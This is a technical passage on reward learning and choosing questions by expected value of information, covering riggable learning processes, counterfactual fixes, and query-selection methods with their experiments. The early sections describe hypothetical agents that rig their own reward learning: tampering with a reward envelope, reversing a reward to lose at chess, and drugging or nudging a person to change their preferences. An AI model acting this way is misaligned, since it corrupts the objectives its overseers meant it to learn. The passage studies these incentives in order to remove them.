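Armstrong and colleagues prove that any biased learning process (they call it "riggable") can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every candidate reward function. In such a process, there is some point at which two actions, a and a′, lead the agent to adopt different reward functions on average, R₁ after a and R₂ after a′. Without changing how the agent learns, one can assign new rewards to the outcomes so that a′ beats a by exactly 1 under every candidate, with R₁ giving 1 to a and 2 to a′, and R₂ giving −1 to a and 0 to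 a′. The agent then chooses a, because it expects 1 from a, judged by R₁, and 0 from a′, judged by R₂. Not every biased learner will make this mistake, since that depends on the actual rewards, but nothing in the learning process prevents it.

An unbiased process does prevent it. The agent's valuation of a policy is

W(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h),

where R(h) is the total reward that R gives to history h. Suppose that π is certain to do better than π′ under every candidate. For each R, pick a number g(R) below every result that π can have under R and above every result that π′ can have. Then W(π) is greater than the average of g(R) over the rewards the agent may learn, and W(π′) is less than that average. In an unbiased process the average is the same for both policies, so the agent prefers π. Armstrong and colleagues prove this under a slightly weaker condition, that the average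 of the learned reward functions is the same for every policy.

The word "certain" matters here. If all the drinks are in the cupboard, an assistant that asks honestly and brings the favourite brings coffee half the time and tea half the time. Under either reward alone, this plan averages 5, less than the 6 for juice, yet the assistant is right to choose it, as it was right to enter the hall in the two-doors example.

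### Why an unbiased process can still go wrong

Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and its reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it gets 1 if its opponent wins. Whether or not it does this, the chance of being rewarded for a white victory is ½, so the process is unbiased. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward.

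In the 2015 paper, Armstrong had already proposed the stricter condition that the agent's actions must not change the expected probability of any objective, even given any further fact. The chess agent fails this test because, given heads, its action determines which side it wants to win.

The 2020 paper calls a process uninfluenceable if the true reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions do not affect. The agent's observations are then just evidence about those facts. For instance, if both parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals something already settled. The drinks example has also worked this way so far, with one true reward and a response model for the answers. Good's theorem applies to uninfluenceable processes if its other assumptions hold.

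Armstrong and colleagues show that a counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. It can write its own. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

In a test on a small grid, a robot can collect money, worth 10 under the banker's reward, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor's, and loses 0.1 for most moves. An ordinary learner adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first as its objective. A counterfactual learner uses what the mother would say if asked. When both parents were sure to say "doctor", the ordinary learner asked neither. It stayed undecided between the two rewards and took the money, which it valued at 4.9. Under the doctor's reward, it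 scored −0.1 and the counterfactual learner scored 0.9.

When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the ordinary learner asked the father because he was nearer. This process is unbiased, but the learner averaged 2.45 by the mother's standard, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual learner. The mother's answer was correct by definition, so these results illustrate the theory but provide little evidence of how often real systems would behave this way.

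### What it costs to remove the incentive

To use a counterfactual, designers have to specify in advance whose answer counts, what counts as asking, and what would have happened otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues expect any process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers may therefore have to give up some freedom to correct the process later.

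They also give an algebraic way to make a process unriggable by adding correction terms to the learned rewards. This can produce an objective such as 1.5R − 0.5R′, under which the agent counts a gain for R′ as a loss. The correction prevents the agent from shifting the average, but may leave it working against one of the objectives it was supposed to consider.

A comment on the post about unbiased learning proposes a simpler remedy, in which the agent chooses each action by its current estimate of the reward and updates only after seeing the result. This removes the agent's incentive to steer its learning, but also its incentive to learn. In Armstrong's 2015 example, an agent assigns probability ½ each to valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and can bake one cake or cause three deaths. By its present values, a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks which values are correct,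 it is equally likely to do either, for an average of 1, so it prefers to cause the deaths without asking. Judged by whichever values turn out to be correct, asking is worth ½ · 1 + ½ · 3 = 2. The remedy loses less value if people supply the feedback without waiting for the agent to ask.

The hardest cases are those in which the agent changes the person and not just the answer. The same comment describes an agent that can give someone heroin or ask first. If it gives the drug, it sees the person's ecstasy and concludes that giving it was worth 5 and asking would have been worth 7. If it asks, the person says no, and it concludes that giving the drug is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is better by 2 under both conclusions, but the agent gives the drug because it values each action by the conclusion it would reach after taking it, and so compares 5 with 1.

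A question can change someone's preferences too. If "You'd like tea, wouldn't you?" really makes the person want tea, their yes is true, and the tea is worth 10 by their new preferences but still only 5 on average by their old ones. Good's theorem does not apply here because it assumes that learning does not change the utility function. Stuart Russell has raised a similar worry about social media algorithms, which may have an incentive to make their users' preferences easier to satisfy.

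An assistant that serves the preferences the person would have had without the question has no incentive to change them. But it would also ignore changes the person would welcome. If someone tried a new tea at the assistant's suggestion and came to love it, the assistant would keep serving them coffee.

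## Which question has the greatest value for the decision?

As long as asking does not change what the person wants, a free question never has a negative EVOI. An agent that can ask one free question before it acts should therefore ask the one with the highest EVOI. Finding that question can take a lot of computation, because there may be infinitely many candidates and the agent has to find its best plan after every possible answer to each one.

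### Choosing a threshold

Chajewska and colleagues designed interviews about prenatal testing that use standard gambles. Each question amounts to "Is this outcome worth more than s to you?", on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The program has to choose the outcome and threshold s that together maximise the EVOI.

Only a few of the infinitely many thresholds can be the best. Suppose juice is worth 6, and coffee is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10. Without asking, the assistant brings juice, since coffee is worth 5 on average. It can ask whether coffee is worth more than s, and bring coffee after a "yes".

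| Threshold s | EVOI |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.35 |

The best threshold is 6, where coffee and juice are equally good. Chajewska and colleagues prove that when the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the best threshold is always a point where two strategies tie. They also prove that, as the utility of one outcome varies, the number of strategies that can be optimal is at most the number of nodes in the decision tree. The program therefore has a fairly short list of thresholds to check for each outcome.

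They tested the method on a model with 108 outcomes and the recorded utility functions of 51 pregnant women, using four fifths of the functions to estimate the prior and the rest as test cases. The program stopped asking questions when the expected loss from acting on the information it had fell below a set threshold. With the looser of two thresholds, it asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and its recommendation fell short of the best strategy by an average of 0.01 to 0.04. With the stricter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions and fell short by 0.001 to 0.015. Some women would have had much larger losses than average, up to 0.28 with the looser threshold and 0.087 with the stricter one.

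The questions were also fairly easy. People answer a standard gamble least reliably near the point where they are indifferent, and the program's thresholds averaged 0.21 away from that point. But the answers came from utility functions recorded for an earlier study, so the test could not show how tiredness or confusion would affect a real interview.

### Expected Myopic Gain

Cohn and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent in an MDP that can ask its operator about a reward or a transition probability. They call their measure Expected Myopic Gain. Let π* be the agent's best policy before it asks, and π_y its best policy after answer y. If only the reward is unknown, the gain from hearing y in reply to question q is

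Gain(q, y) = V(π_y, r̄_y) − V(π*, r̄_y),

and the expected gain is the average of this over the possible answers. Both terms use r̄_y, the mean reward under the updated belief. It may seem more natural to subtract the value the agent expected before it asked, but then bad news would look like a loss even when it helps the agent.

For example, suppose tea is worth 5 and coffee is worth either 10 or 4, with equal probability. The assistant plans to bring coffee, which is worth 7 on average, but first asks how much the person likes it.

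| Answer | Best drink afterward | Change in expected value | Gain under the updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee is worth 10 | Coffee | 10 − 7 = 3 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Coffee is worth 4 | Tea | 5 − 7 = −2 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second answer is useful because it prevents a mistake, even though it lowers the assistant's expectations. The first answer is good news but doesn't change the plan. The averages are equal because the original plan's value, averaged over the answers, is still 7. Expected Myopic Gain is therefore the EVOI, calculated so that no single answer appears to have a negative value.

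Cohn and colleagues prove that the question with the highest expected gain is optimal if the agent can ask exactly one question, in its current state, and never changes the policy it chooses after the answer.

They tested the method on two small problems. In one, an agent makes two moves through a branching tree. In the other, it crosses a grid of nine squares, where the reward for each square can be −10, −2, 0 or 1. The agent could ask about the reward in one state. The table shows how much the answer improved the agent's total reward, averaged over ten runs with 10,000 randomly drawn problems each.

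| Problem | Random question | Expected Myopic Gain | Best fixed question | All-knowing choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.127 |
| Grid | 0.851 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 4.04 |

The best fixed question is the single question that had the highest average over all the problems in a run. The all-knowing choice is the best question for each problem. No real agent could use either rule, since both depend on knowing the answers in advance. In the grid, the best squares to ask about are the two next to the start, because the agent has to pass through one of them and can choose which. They are equally good in advance, but one always does slightly better in a given sample, which helps to explain the gap between 1.23 and 1.34. In the tree, choosing the question carefully added less than 10% to the value of a random one.

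The method also did well when its assumptions did not hold. When the agent could ask two questions about the grid's rewards, choosing each one myopically improved the total by 2.31, compared with 2.13 for the best fixed pair. The myopic agent had the advantage of choosing its second question after getting the first answer. But a myopic rule can also fail completely, as in Boutilier's ring of six outcomes, where no single question has any value but three together have a lot.

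### Asking which plan is best

An agent that could ask anything would ask for the best policy, but the person would then have to do all the planning. Suppose instead that a question may have only k possible answers. Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014), in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, prove that no such question has a higher EVOI than the best question of the form "Which of these k plans is best?", so the agent can consider only questions of that form without losing any value.

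The proof turns any question into a choice between plans. Take a question with k answers, and let πⱼ be the policy the agent would follow after answer j. Now replace the question with "Which of π₁, …, πₖ is best?" and let the agent follow whichever policy the person names. If the true reward is r, the original question leads to each πⱼ with probability P(j | r), so its expected value is an average of the values V(πⱼ, r). The new question leads to the largest of them. Since an average can't exceed the largest value,

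Σᵣ P(r) Σⱼ P(j | r) V(πⱼ, r) ≤ Σᵣ P(r) maxⱼ V(πⱼ, r).

In the standard gamble from the first section, the assistant offered a choice between juice and a lottery that gives coffee with probability 0.7 and tea otherwise. The assistant would bring coffee if the person chose the lottery and tea if they chose the juice. The proof replaces this gamble with the question "Coffee or tea?", which is just as informative and much easier to understand.

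The result assumes that the person can identify the best plan without error. But someone may answer a simple question about their tastes more reliably than they can choose between complicated plans, and the simple question may then be worth more.

The result also fails for a series of questions. *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems* (Cohn, 2016) gives an example with four options that the person might rank in any order. Suppose the options are coffee, tea, juice and water, and the assistant can ask two questions with two answers each. If it asks "Coffee or tea?" and the person says "coffee", three drinks could still be the favourite, and one more comparison cannot settle which. The assistant can instead ask whether the favourite is hot or cold, and then find out which of the two remaining drinks it is.

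Cohn proves that questions of this second type, which ask which of k sets contains the best plan, are sufficient for a series of any length. To find the best series of n questions, the agent can find the best single question with kⁿ answers and split it into stages. These questions can be hard for a person to answer, because many sets of plans have no description as natural as "hot drinks" or "cold drinks".

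### A good question is also a good menu

An assistant can treat "Coffee or tea?" as a question or as an offer. If it is an offer, the person simply gets the drink they pick. If it is a question, the assistant may use the answer to bring something else. Each use has its own measure of value. For a set S of options, write y for the option the person picks. The expected utility of selection is the expected value of getting that option:

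EUS(S) = Σ_y P(y) V(y, r̄_y)

The expected posterior utility is the expected value of the best option after the agent has heard the choice, whether or not that option was in S:

EPU(S) = Σ_y P(y) max_π V(π, r̄_y)

The question's EVOI is EPU(S) minus the value of the agent's best plan without asking, so the question with the highest EPU also has the highest EVOI. If the answers are error-free, the values for the drinks are as follows.

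| Options offered | EUS | EPU |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee or tea | 10 | 10 |
| Juice or coffee | 8 | 10 |
| Juice or tea | 8 | 10 |

A person who prefers juice to coffee must have reward 2. For this person, the juice is worth 6, but if the assistant infers the reward and brings tea instead, the tea is worth 10. "Juice or coffee?" is therefore as valuable as "Coffee or tea?" if the assistant uses the answer to decide which drink to bring, but less valuable if it just hands over the drink the person picks.

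Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, show that under very general assumptions the best set of k options to offer is also the best choice question with k options. An agent therefore does not often have to choose between making a good offer and asking an informative question. *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives the full proof.

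First, EPU(S) is at least as high as EUS(S) for every set S, since the agent can always deliver the option the person picked. Second, for any set S there is a set T(S) whose EUS is at least as high as the EPU of S. T(S) replaces each option in S with the plan the agent would choose if the person picked that option. For "juice or coffee", the replacements are tea and coffee. The person picks the best of these plans directly, which by the inequality in the previous proof is at least as good as the agent's choice after hearing the original answer. Together, the two steps show that the highest EPU equals the highest EUS, so a set with the highest EUS must also have the highest EPU.

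This saves a lot of computation, because the agent can calculate the EUS without planning again after every possible answer. Preference interviews are often criticized for asking about imaginary options. The agent never needs to do this if answers are error-free, because some set of real options is always at least as informative.

The options in the best set need not be good on average. Viappiani and Boutilier illustrate this with four laptops and two equally likely types of buyer, one who cares only about speed and one who cares only about battery life. Two of the laptops are compromises and have the highest average utility. Offering both compromises has an EUS of 0.6, while offering the fastest laptop and the one with the longest battery life has an EUS of 1.0.

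### Building the set one option at a time

With n options, there are about nᵏ/k! sets of size k, so checking all of them soon becomes impractical. Greedy construction starts with the best single option and repeatedly adds whichever option raises the EUS most. In the drinks example, it starts with juice, which has an EUS of 6, and adds coffee or tea to reach 8, but the best pair has an EUS of 10.

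Greedy construction can't do much worse than this, because the EUS has diminishing returns when answers are error-free: adding an option to a set never raises the EUS by more than adding it to a smaller part of that set. A general theorem about such functions guarantees that, if no utility is negative, the greedy set reaches at least

1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ

of the highest possible EUS. This is 75% for k = 2 and falls towards 63% as k grows. The drinks reach 80%.

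The guarantee covers the total utility, not the improvement from asking, so it is weaker than it looks. If every drink were worth 100 more, the best pair would have an EUS of 110, and 75% of that is 82.5. The assistant could get 106 by bringing juice without asking anything, so even a question with no value would meet the guarantee. An example with four equally likely rewards shows that the same percentage does not hold for the EVOI itself, although Cohn states that it does.

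| Drink | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Tea | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Juice | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cocoa | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.75 |

Greedy construction starts with juice and adds cocoa, because cocoa raises the EUS by 2.25, while coffee or tea would raise it by 2. If the person picks cocoa, the assistant brings cocoa. If they pick juice, it brings tea, which is right in two of the three remaining cases. The EPU is (15 + 0 + 10 + 10)/4 = 8.75, so the EVOI is 2.75. "Coffee or tea?" has an EVOI of 4, so the greedy question achieves 69% of the highest possible EVOI, below the supposed minimum of 75%.

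Viappiani and Boutilier also use the replacement step from their proof as a search method, which they call query iteration. The agent starts with a set of options, replaces each option as described above, and repeats until the EUS stops rising. One step turns "juice or coffee" into "tea or coffee", the best pair. But the method can get stuck, for example when the set contains only juice and the replacement is juice again.

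In simulations with a database of 187 student rentals, an exhaustive search for the best set took 2.6 seconds for pairs and 98 seconds for sets of three. Greedy construction took less than 0.1 seconds for either, and query iteration about 0.01 seconds. With pairs and error-free answers, greedy construction led to the best apartment after roughly 10 to 15 questions, only slightly more than with optimal questions.

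### Questions about policies

In an MDP, the options are policies, and there are usually far too many to list, even once. Zhang and colleagues found a way to carry out greedy construction without listing them. Suppose the set already contains some policies, and let b_r be the value of the best of these under candidate reward r. Adding a policy π raises the EUS by

Σᵣ P(r) max(V(π, r) − b_r, 0),

since the person will pick the new policy only under the rewards for which it is better. Without the maximum, this would be linear in the occupancy measure of π, and the agent could find the best addition by linear programming. Zhang and colleagues deal with the maximum by adding a variable z_r for each candidate, which is 1 if the new policy counts under that reward and 0 if it doesn't. The task is then to choose the occupancy measure x, the variables z_r and the improvements y_r so as to

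maximise Σᵣ P(r) y_r, subject to

y_r ≤ Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) r(s, a) − b_r + M(1 − z_r) and y_r ≤ M z_r,

where M is a very large number and x has to satisfy the usual constraints on occupancy measures. If z_r is 1, the first limit applies and y_r can be as large as the true improvement. If z_r is 0, the second limit applies and y_r cannot be above zero. This is a mixed integer linear program, for which standard software exists. The agent solves one for each policy in the question. In the worst case, the time needed grows very quickly with the number of candidate rewards, because each new candidate doubles the number of combinations of z_r.

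Once the program has fixed the z_r, the new policy is the best one for the mean reward of the candidates with z_r = 1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an optimal question needs only policies that are optimal for the mean reward of some subset of the candidates. In the drinks example, coffee is best for reward 1 alone, tea for reward 2 alone, and juice for the mean of both. Ten candidates have 1,023 non-empty subsets, however many policies the MDP allows.

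Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that collects rocks while it moves north through a grid 5 squares wide and 30 long. Each of ten equally likely candidate rewards made a different group of rocks worth collecting and gave −1 for all the others. Each question offered a choice of two policies. The greedy question was about as valuable as the optimal one and much faster to find. It was always better than the best of 10 randomly generated questions. It also beat the best of 50 when the valuable rocks were worth 5 under one candidate and 1 under the rest, because random generation rarely produced a policy that collected the few rocks worth 5.

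### From policies to short trajectories

A person can hardly compare two complete policies but can compare two short trajectories. Cohn's query projection addresses this in two steps. The agent first finds the most valuable question, ignoring whether anyone could answer it. It then searches the questions it can actually ask for the one whose answer best predicts the answer to that ideal question, meaning the one that minimises H, the expected entropy remaining about the ideal answer. The agent does its computationally intensive planning in the first step and does not have to repeat it for each question it could ask.

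Cohn proves that the EVOI of the substitute falls short of the EVOI of the ideal question by at most

(1 − 2^(−H)) × (highest possible value − lowest possible value),

with H in bits. For example, suppose the ideal question is "Coffee or tea?" with a certain answer, and the assistant can only get an answer that is right 80% of the time. About 0.72 bits of entropy remain, so the bound is 0.39 × 10, or 3.9. The actual loss is 2, since the EVOI falls from 4 to 2. The bound guarantees very little here, but it reaches zero when the substitute reveals the ideal answer completely. If no available question resembles the ideal one, projection can choose badly, because the agent picks its ideal without considering what it can ask.

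Zhang and colleagues convert questions about policies into questions about trajectories that all start in the same state. For each policy in the ideal question, the robot picks a candidate reward under which that policy is the best of the set, and shows the first few steps of the optimal behaviour for that reward. The robot chooses the starting state that should reveal most about the answer to the ideal question. The simulated person picks the trajectory closest to what they would do, rather than the one with the highest reward, because a good policy may spend its first steps travelling towards a reward that the trajectory is too short to show.

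An experiment on the rock problem compared projection with two earlier methods, using 5 or 10 candidate rewards, trajectories of 4 steps and 40 trials per setting. One earlier method chooses the question with the largest expected change in the belief, and the other chooses the one with the greatest distance between its trajectories. With two trajectories per question, projection gave a higher EVOI than both, and its lead was larger when the stakes were higher under some candidates than others. The lead shrank as the number of trajectories rose to 4 or 8, because almost any question with that many possible answers reveals a good deal. It would also shrink over a long series of questions, where a good strategy is to rule out about half of the remaining candidates each time.

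A driving problem shows how the methods differ. The robot does not know whether its operator wants to avoid other cars or hit them, or which lane the operator prefers. The method based on distance asks the operator to compare a trajectory in the far left lane with one in the far right lane. These trajectories look very different, but the answer does not reveal whether the operator wants a collision, which matters far more than the lane. A better question pairs a trajectory that hits a car with one that avoids it.

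### What mistakes in the answers change

Zhang and colleagues leave mistaken answers to future work. Viappiani and Boutilier do analyse them, and their results depend on the type of error.

In the simplest model, the person picks each inferior option with the same small probability, however bad it is. The best set of at most k options is then still the best question with at most k options. That set may have fewer than k options, because a longer menu gives people more chances to make a mistake. If the answer to "Coffee or tea?" is right only 55% of the time, offering both drinks has an EUS of 5.5, so offering juice alone is better. The guarantee for greedy construction no longer applies, since adding an option can now lower the EUS. A randomised version of greedy construction still reaches at least 37% of the maximum on average.

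For the exponential response model from the first section, Viappiani and Boutilier show that with two options, errors lower the EUS by at most about 0.279/β, where β measures the person's reliability. The loss is greatest when the options differ in utility by 1.279/β, because each mistake loses less utility when the difference is smaller, and mistakes are rarer when it is larger. The best set to offer is therefore nearly the best question, with an EPU at most 0.279/β below the maximum.

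For the drinks with β = 0.2, the bound is about 1.4. Offering coffee or tea has an EUS of 8.8, which is 1.2 less than without errors. The EVOI of "Coffee or tea?" falls from 4 to 2.8, while the EVOI of "Juice or coffee?", one of the two questions that greedy construction could produce, falls from 4 to 1.3. "Coffee or tea?" is much better because coffee and tea are further apart in value than juice and coffee are.

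When answers are very unreliable, the bound can exceed the most an agent could gain by asking. In one of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples, with five products, utilities between 0 and 1, and β = 1, the best question has an EVOI of 0.020, while the best pair to offer has an EVOI of only 0.005 when used as a question. The loss of 0.015 from asking about that pair is far below the bound of 0.279, but it is three quarters of the available value.

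## How do other rules for choosing questions compare with value of information?

Suppose the person is also equally likely to prefer a red cup or a blue one, but there is only one cup in the house. An error-free answer to "Red or blue?" removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the reward, but the question has an EVOI of zero because the assistant will use the same cup either way. An answer to "Coffee or tea?" that is correct 80% of the time removes only 0.28 bits, but that question has an EVOI of 2. An agent that chose the question that most reduced its uncertainty would therefore ask about the cup.

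Researchers still use rules of this kind, largely because they take much less computation than EVOI.

### Information gain

With H(b) for the entropy of the belief b, the information gain from a question q is

IG(q) = H(b) − Σ_y P(y) H(b_y), where H(b) = −Σᵣ b(r) log₂ b(r).

An equivalent form is

IG(q) = H(y) − Σᵣ P(r) H(y | r).

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the true reward, which comes from the person's errors. For the 80% answer, the two terms are 1 bit and 0.72 bits. The second form also shows why information gain takes little computation. The agent needs only the probability of each answer under each candidate reward, and does no planning.

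Information gain is the EVOI for an unusual decision, in which the agent only states a probability for each candidate reward and is scored by the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. The agent maximizes its expected score by stating its actual belief b, which gives −H(b). On average, hearing an answer raises this expected score by exactly the information gain.

For other decisions, information gain only sets an upper limit. If all policy values lie within a range of width R, then

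EVOI(q) ≤ R √(½ ln 2 · IG(q)),

by a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. For the 80% answer the limit is 3.1, and the true EVOI is 2. A question that reveals almost nothing therefore can't be worth much, but a question that reveals a lot may still be worthless.

### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, use a different measure for a simulated car that asks people to compare trajectories. After an answer y, the agent multiplies the probability of each candidate reward by P(y | r). Before rescaling, these products add up to P(y), so the answer has removed a "volume" of 1 − P(y). The expected volume removed is

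Σ_y P(y)(1 − P(y)) = 1 − Σ_y P(y)².

This quantity is largest when all the answers are equally likely. If people never made mistakes, the same would be true of information gain. Sadigh and colleagues proved a limit on the number of questions needed by their method. In their driving tests, it learned faster than methods that did not choose or construct questions this way.

But answers can be equally likely because the person has no reason to prefer either option. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove that a question with identical options removes the greatest possible volume.

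| Question | Information gain (bits) | Volume removed | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cup or blue cup? | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coffee or tea? (80% right) | 0.28 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Coffee or the same coffee? | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

They conclude that volume removal had worked in practice only because search programs tend to get stuck on more informative questions before they find the useless ones. Even those more informative questions can be very hard to answer. If a robot's ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, the robot may ask the person to compare 4.9 with 5.1, which look the same. Information gain penalises such a question, because the person's answer would be close to a coin toss whatever the true reward. The two measures take about the same amount of computation.

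Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks, using 100 random reward functions for each, and information gain recovered the true reward faster in all four. They also tested both methods with people: 15 in two of the simulations and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method and found the information gain questions easier. In the two simulations, people also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. But in the tests without people, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did, so much of its advantage in ease seems to come from how hard the volume removal questions were.

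### Disagreement between candidate rewards

An agent can also ask about the situation in which its candidate rewards disagree most about what to do. Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, study a rule of this type called Active Sampling, which Lopes, Melo and Montesano proposed in 2009. The agent picks a state and asks which action the person would take there. If each candidate reward has a single best action in that state, and action a is best with probability pₐ, the disagreement is the average over all actions of

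−pₐ log₂ pₐ − (1 − pₐ) log₂(1 − pₐ).

For the drinks, coffee and tea contribute 1 bit each and juice contributes nothing, so the disagreement is 0.67. If juice were worth 9 instead of 6, the EVPI would fall from 4 to 1, but the disagreement would stay the same. The measure doesn't account for how much a wrong action would lose or how likely the agent is to reach the state.

Cohn and colleagues compared Active Sampling with Expected Myopic Gain, their version of EVOI. The first test used a grid of 441 squares with 2,500 candidate rewards and a simulated operator who answered up to five questions. Expected Myopic Gain was best for the first question at every discount factor, as theory requires. After that, the results depended on how much the future mattered:

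- With a discount factor of 0.2, Expected Myopic Gain stayed well ahead, and Active Sampling did about as well as random questions. Only the squares near the start mattered, and Active Sampling often asked about others.
- With a factor of 0.99, Active Sampling was better after four and five questions.
- With a factor of 0.999, Expected Myopic Gain was ahead again. Almost all the reward now came from the place where the agent finally settled, so it asked about the area around the goal.

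The second test was a driving problem with 1,000 candidate rewards and too many possible questions to check them all. Active Sampling evaluated a question about 200 times faster than Expected Myopic Gain, because it did not have to make a new plan for each answer. Active Sampling found the better question when there was less than about three seconds to choose, and Expected Myopic Gain did when there was more time. A combination that used Active Sampling to rank 16 random questions and Expected Myopic Gain to choose among the top few matched or beat both methods at every time limit.

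In these tests a computer program played the operator. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, had 22 people answer questions from a simulated car while it drove. In one version, the car asked a question when the question's expected value of information (EVOI) was high enough. In another, it asked when it was very uncertain about the value of its best action, and in a third, it asked at random.

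| | EVOI | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.24 | 10.33 | 8.81 |
| Repeated questions | 0 | 8.51 | 1.03 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| "Drove in the way I wanted" (out of 7) | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 |

The EVOI version asked the fewest questions and kept closest to people's preferred speeds, though its lead over the uncertainty version in the last row was not statistically significant. The published formula for EVOI is mistaken. It uses the average value of a fully informed driver, which no question can change in expectation, so every question would have an EVOI of zero. The written description correctly uses the value of the best action under the updated belief, and the program presumably calculated that.

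EVOI also did best in a simulated recommendation system with 10,000 items. In *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation*, Biyik, Yao and colleagues (2023) had the system ask each user 20 questions about sets of five items and about qualities such as how funny a film is. The system made better recommendations at every stage when it chose questions by EVOI than when it chose them by information gain or by the entropy of the expected answer.

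### Asking only about the difference between plans

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, keep information gain but change what the information is about. Their agent draws several reward functions from its belief and finds the best policy for each. It then picks the two policies, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in value is most uncertain, and asks the question with the greatest information gain about

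V(π₁, r) − V(π₂, r).

Anything the two policies have in common cancels out. In the paper's example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Both of its plausible routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. Similarly, the cup question would score zero, because every plan for bringing a drink uses the same cup.

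Lindner and colleagues considered asking directly about which policy is best, but an agent could then waste questions comparing policies that are almost equally good. Their own measure isn't quite EVOI either, because the difference in value between two policies can be very uncertain even when one is almost sure to be better. The agent may then ask a question that is unlikely to change its plan.

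In their clearest test, two simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, learning from ratings of short clips. The table shows the regret after 20 ratings.

| Rule for choosing clips | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Difference between plans, plans updated throughout | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Difference between plans, plans updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

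Plain information gain did no better than random choice, because it spread its questions over the whole corridor. The new method first asked about clips near the start and moved on as the robot learned to go further. It learned the parts of the reward function that mattered for the task, though not necessarily a more accurate reward function overall.

The new method also took about 40 hours to run, compared with 2 to 3 hours for the simpler rules. Updating the plans only once cut this to between 10 and 20 hours. In a simple driving problem, the new method was only slightly better than plain information gain. On a set of standard robot tasks with neural networks and 1,400 comparisons, it did better on average but worse than random choice on a few tasks. The researchers also tried volume removal, which often got stuck.

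### Reducing regret

Regan and Boutilier choose questions for an agent that has no probabilities, only an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each state and action. Each question asks whether a reward is at least b, where b is the midpoint between its bounds, so either answer halves the gap. The simplest rule is to ask about the reward with the widest gap. Their alternative multiplies each gap Δ(s, a) by an occupancy count x(s, a), and asks about the reward with the largest product

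x(s, a) Δ(s, a).

The counts come from the policy that currently minimises the maximum regret and the policy that would beat it by the most in the worst case. The agent doesn't ask about a reward that neither policy ever collects.

In tests on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the regret-guided rule brought the maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, which proves that the agent has found an optimal policy. The gaps still added up to 67.8% of their original total. Asking about the widest gap reduced that total to 15.6% but reduced the regret more slowly. The regret-guided agent therefore found an optimal policy while knowing much less about the reward. It asked no questions about most of the rewards and up to eight about a few important ones.

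In a larger problem with 900 combinations of state and action, an agent had to divide computing resources between two servers. Maximum regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions about roughly 107 of the combinations. This rule needs much more computation than the widest-gap rule, because the agent has to recalculate the minimax regret policy as the bounds change. Exact calculation was practical only for small problems, but an approximation took less than three seconds in the server problem.

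In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh apply minimax regret to the choice of question itself. Their robot has a task, such as turning off a switch, but doesn't know which other features of its surroundings the person would mind it changing, such as whether a carpet is clean, where a box is or whether a door is closed. The robot never changes a feature without permission, and can ask one question about up to k features before it starts.

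The robot first works out which features are relevant. It finds the best plan if it may change any feature, then the best plan if it may not change the features changed by the first plan, and so on. A feature is relevant only if at least one of these plans changes it. In the paper's example, one carpet, two boxes and one door are relevant, while a third box and another door are not, because no optimal plan changes them.

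Next, the robot compares questions by their maximum regret, the most it could lose, over all possible sets of permissions, by asking one question instead of another of the same size. Suppose it can ask about one feature, and crossing the carpet would save 6 steps while opening the door would save 3. Asking about the door has a maximum regret of 6, which occurs if only the carpet is allowed. Asking about the carpet has a maximum regret of 3, which occurs if only the door is allowed, so the robot should ask about the carpet.

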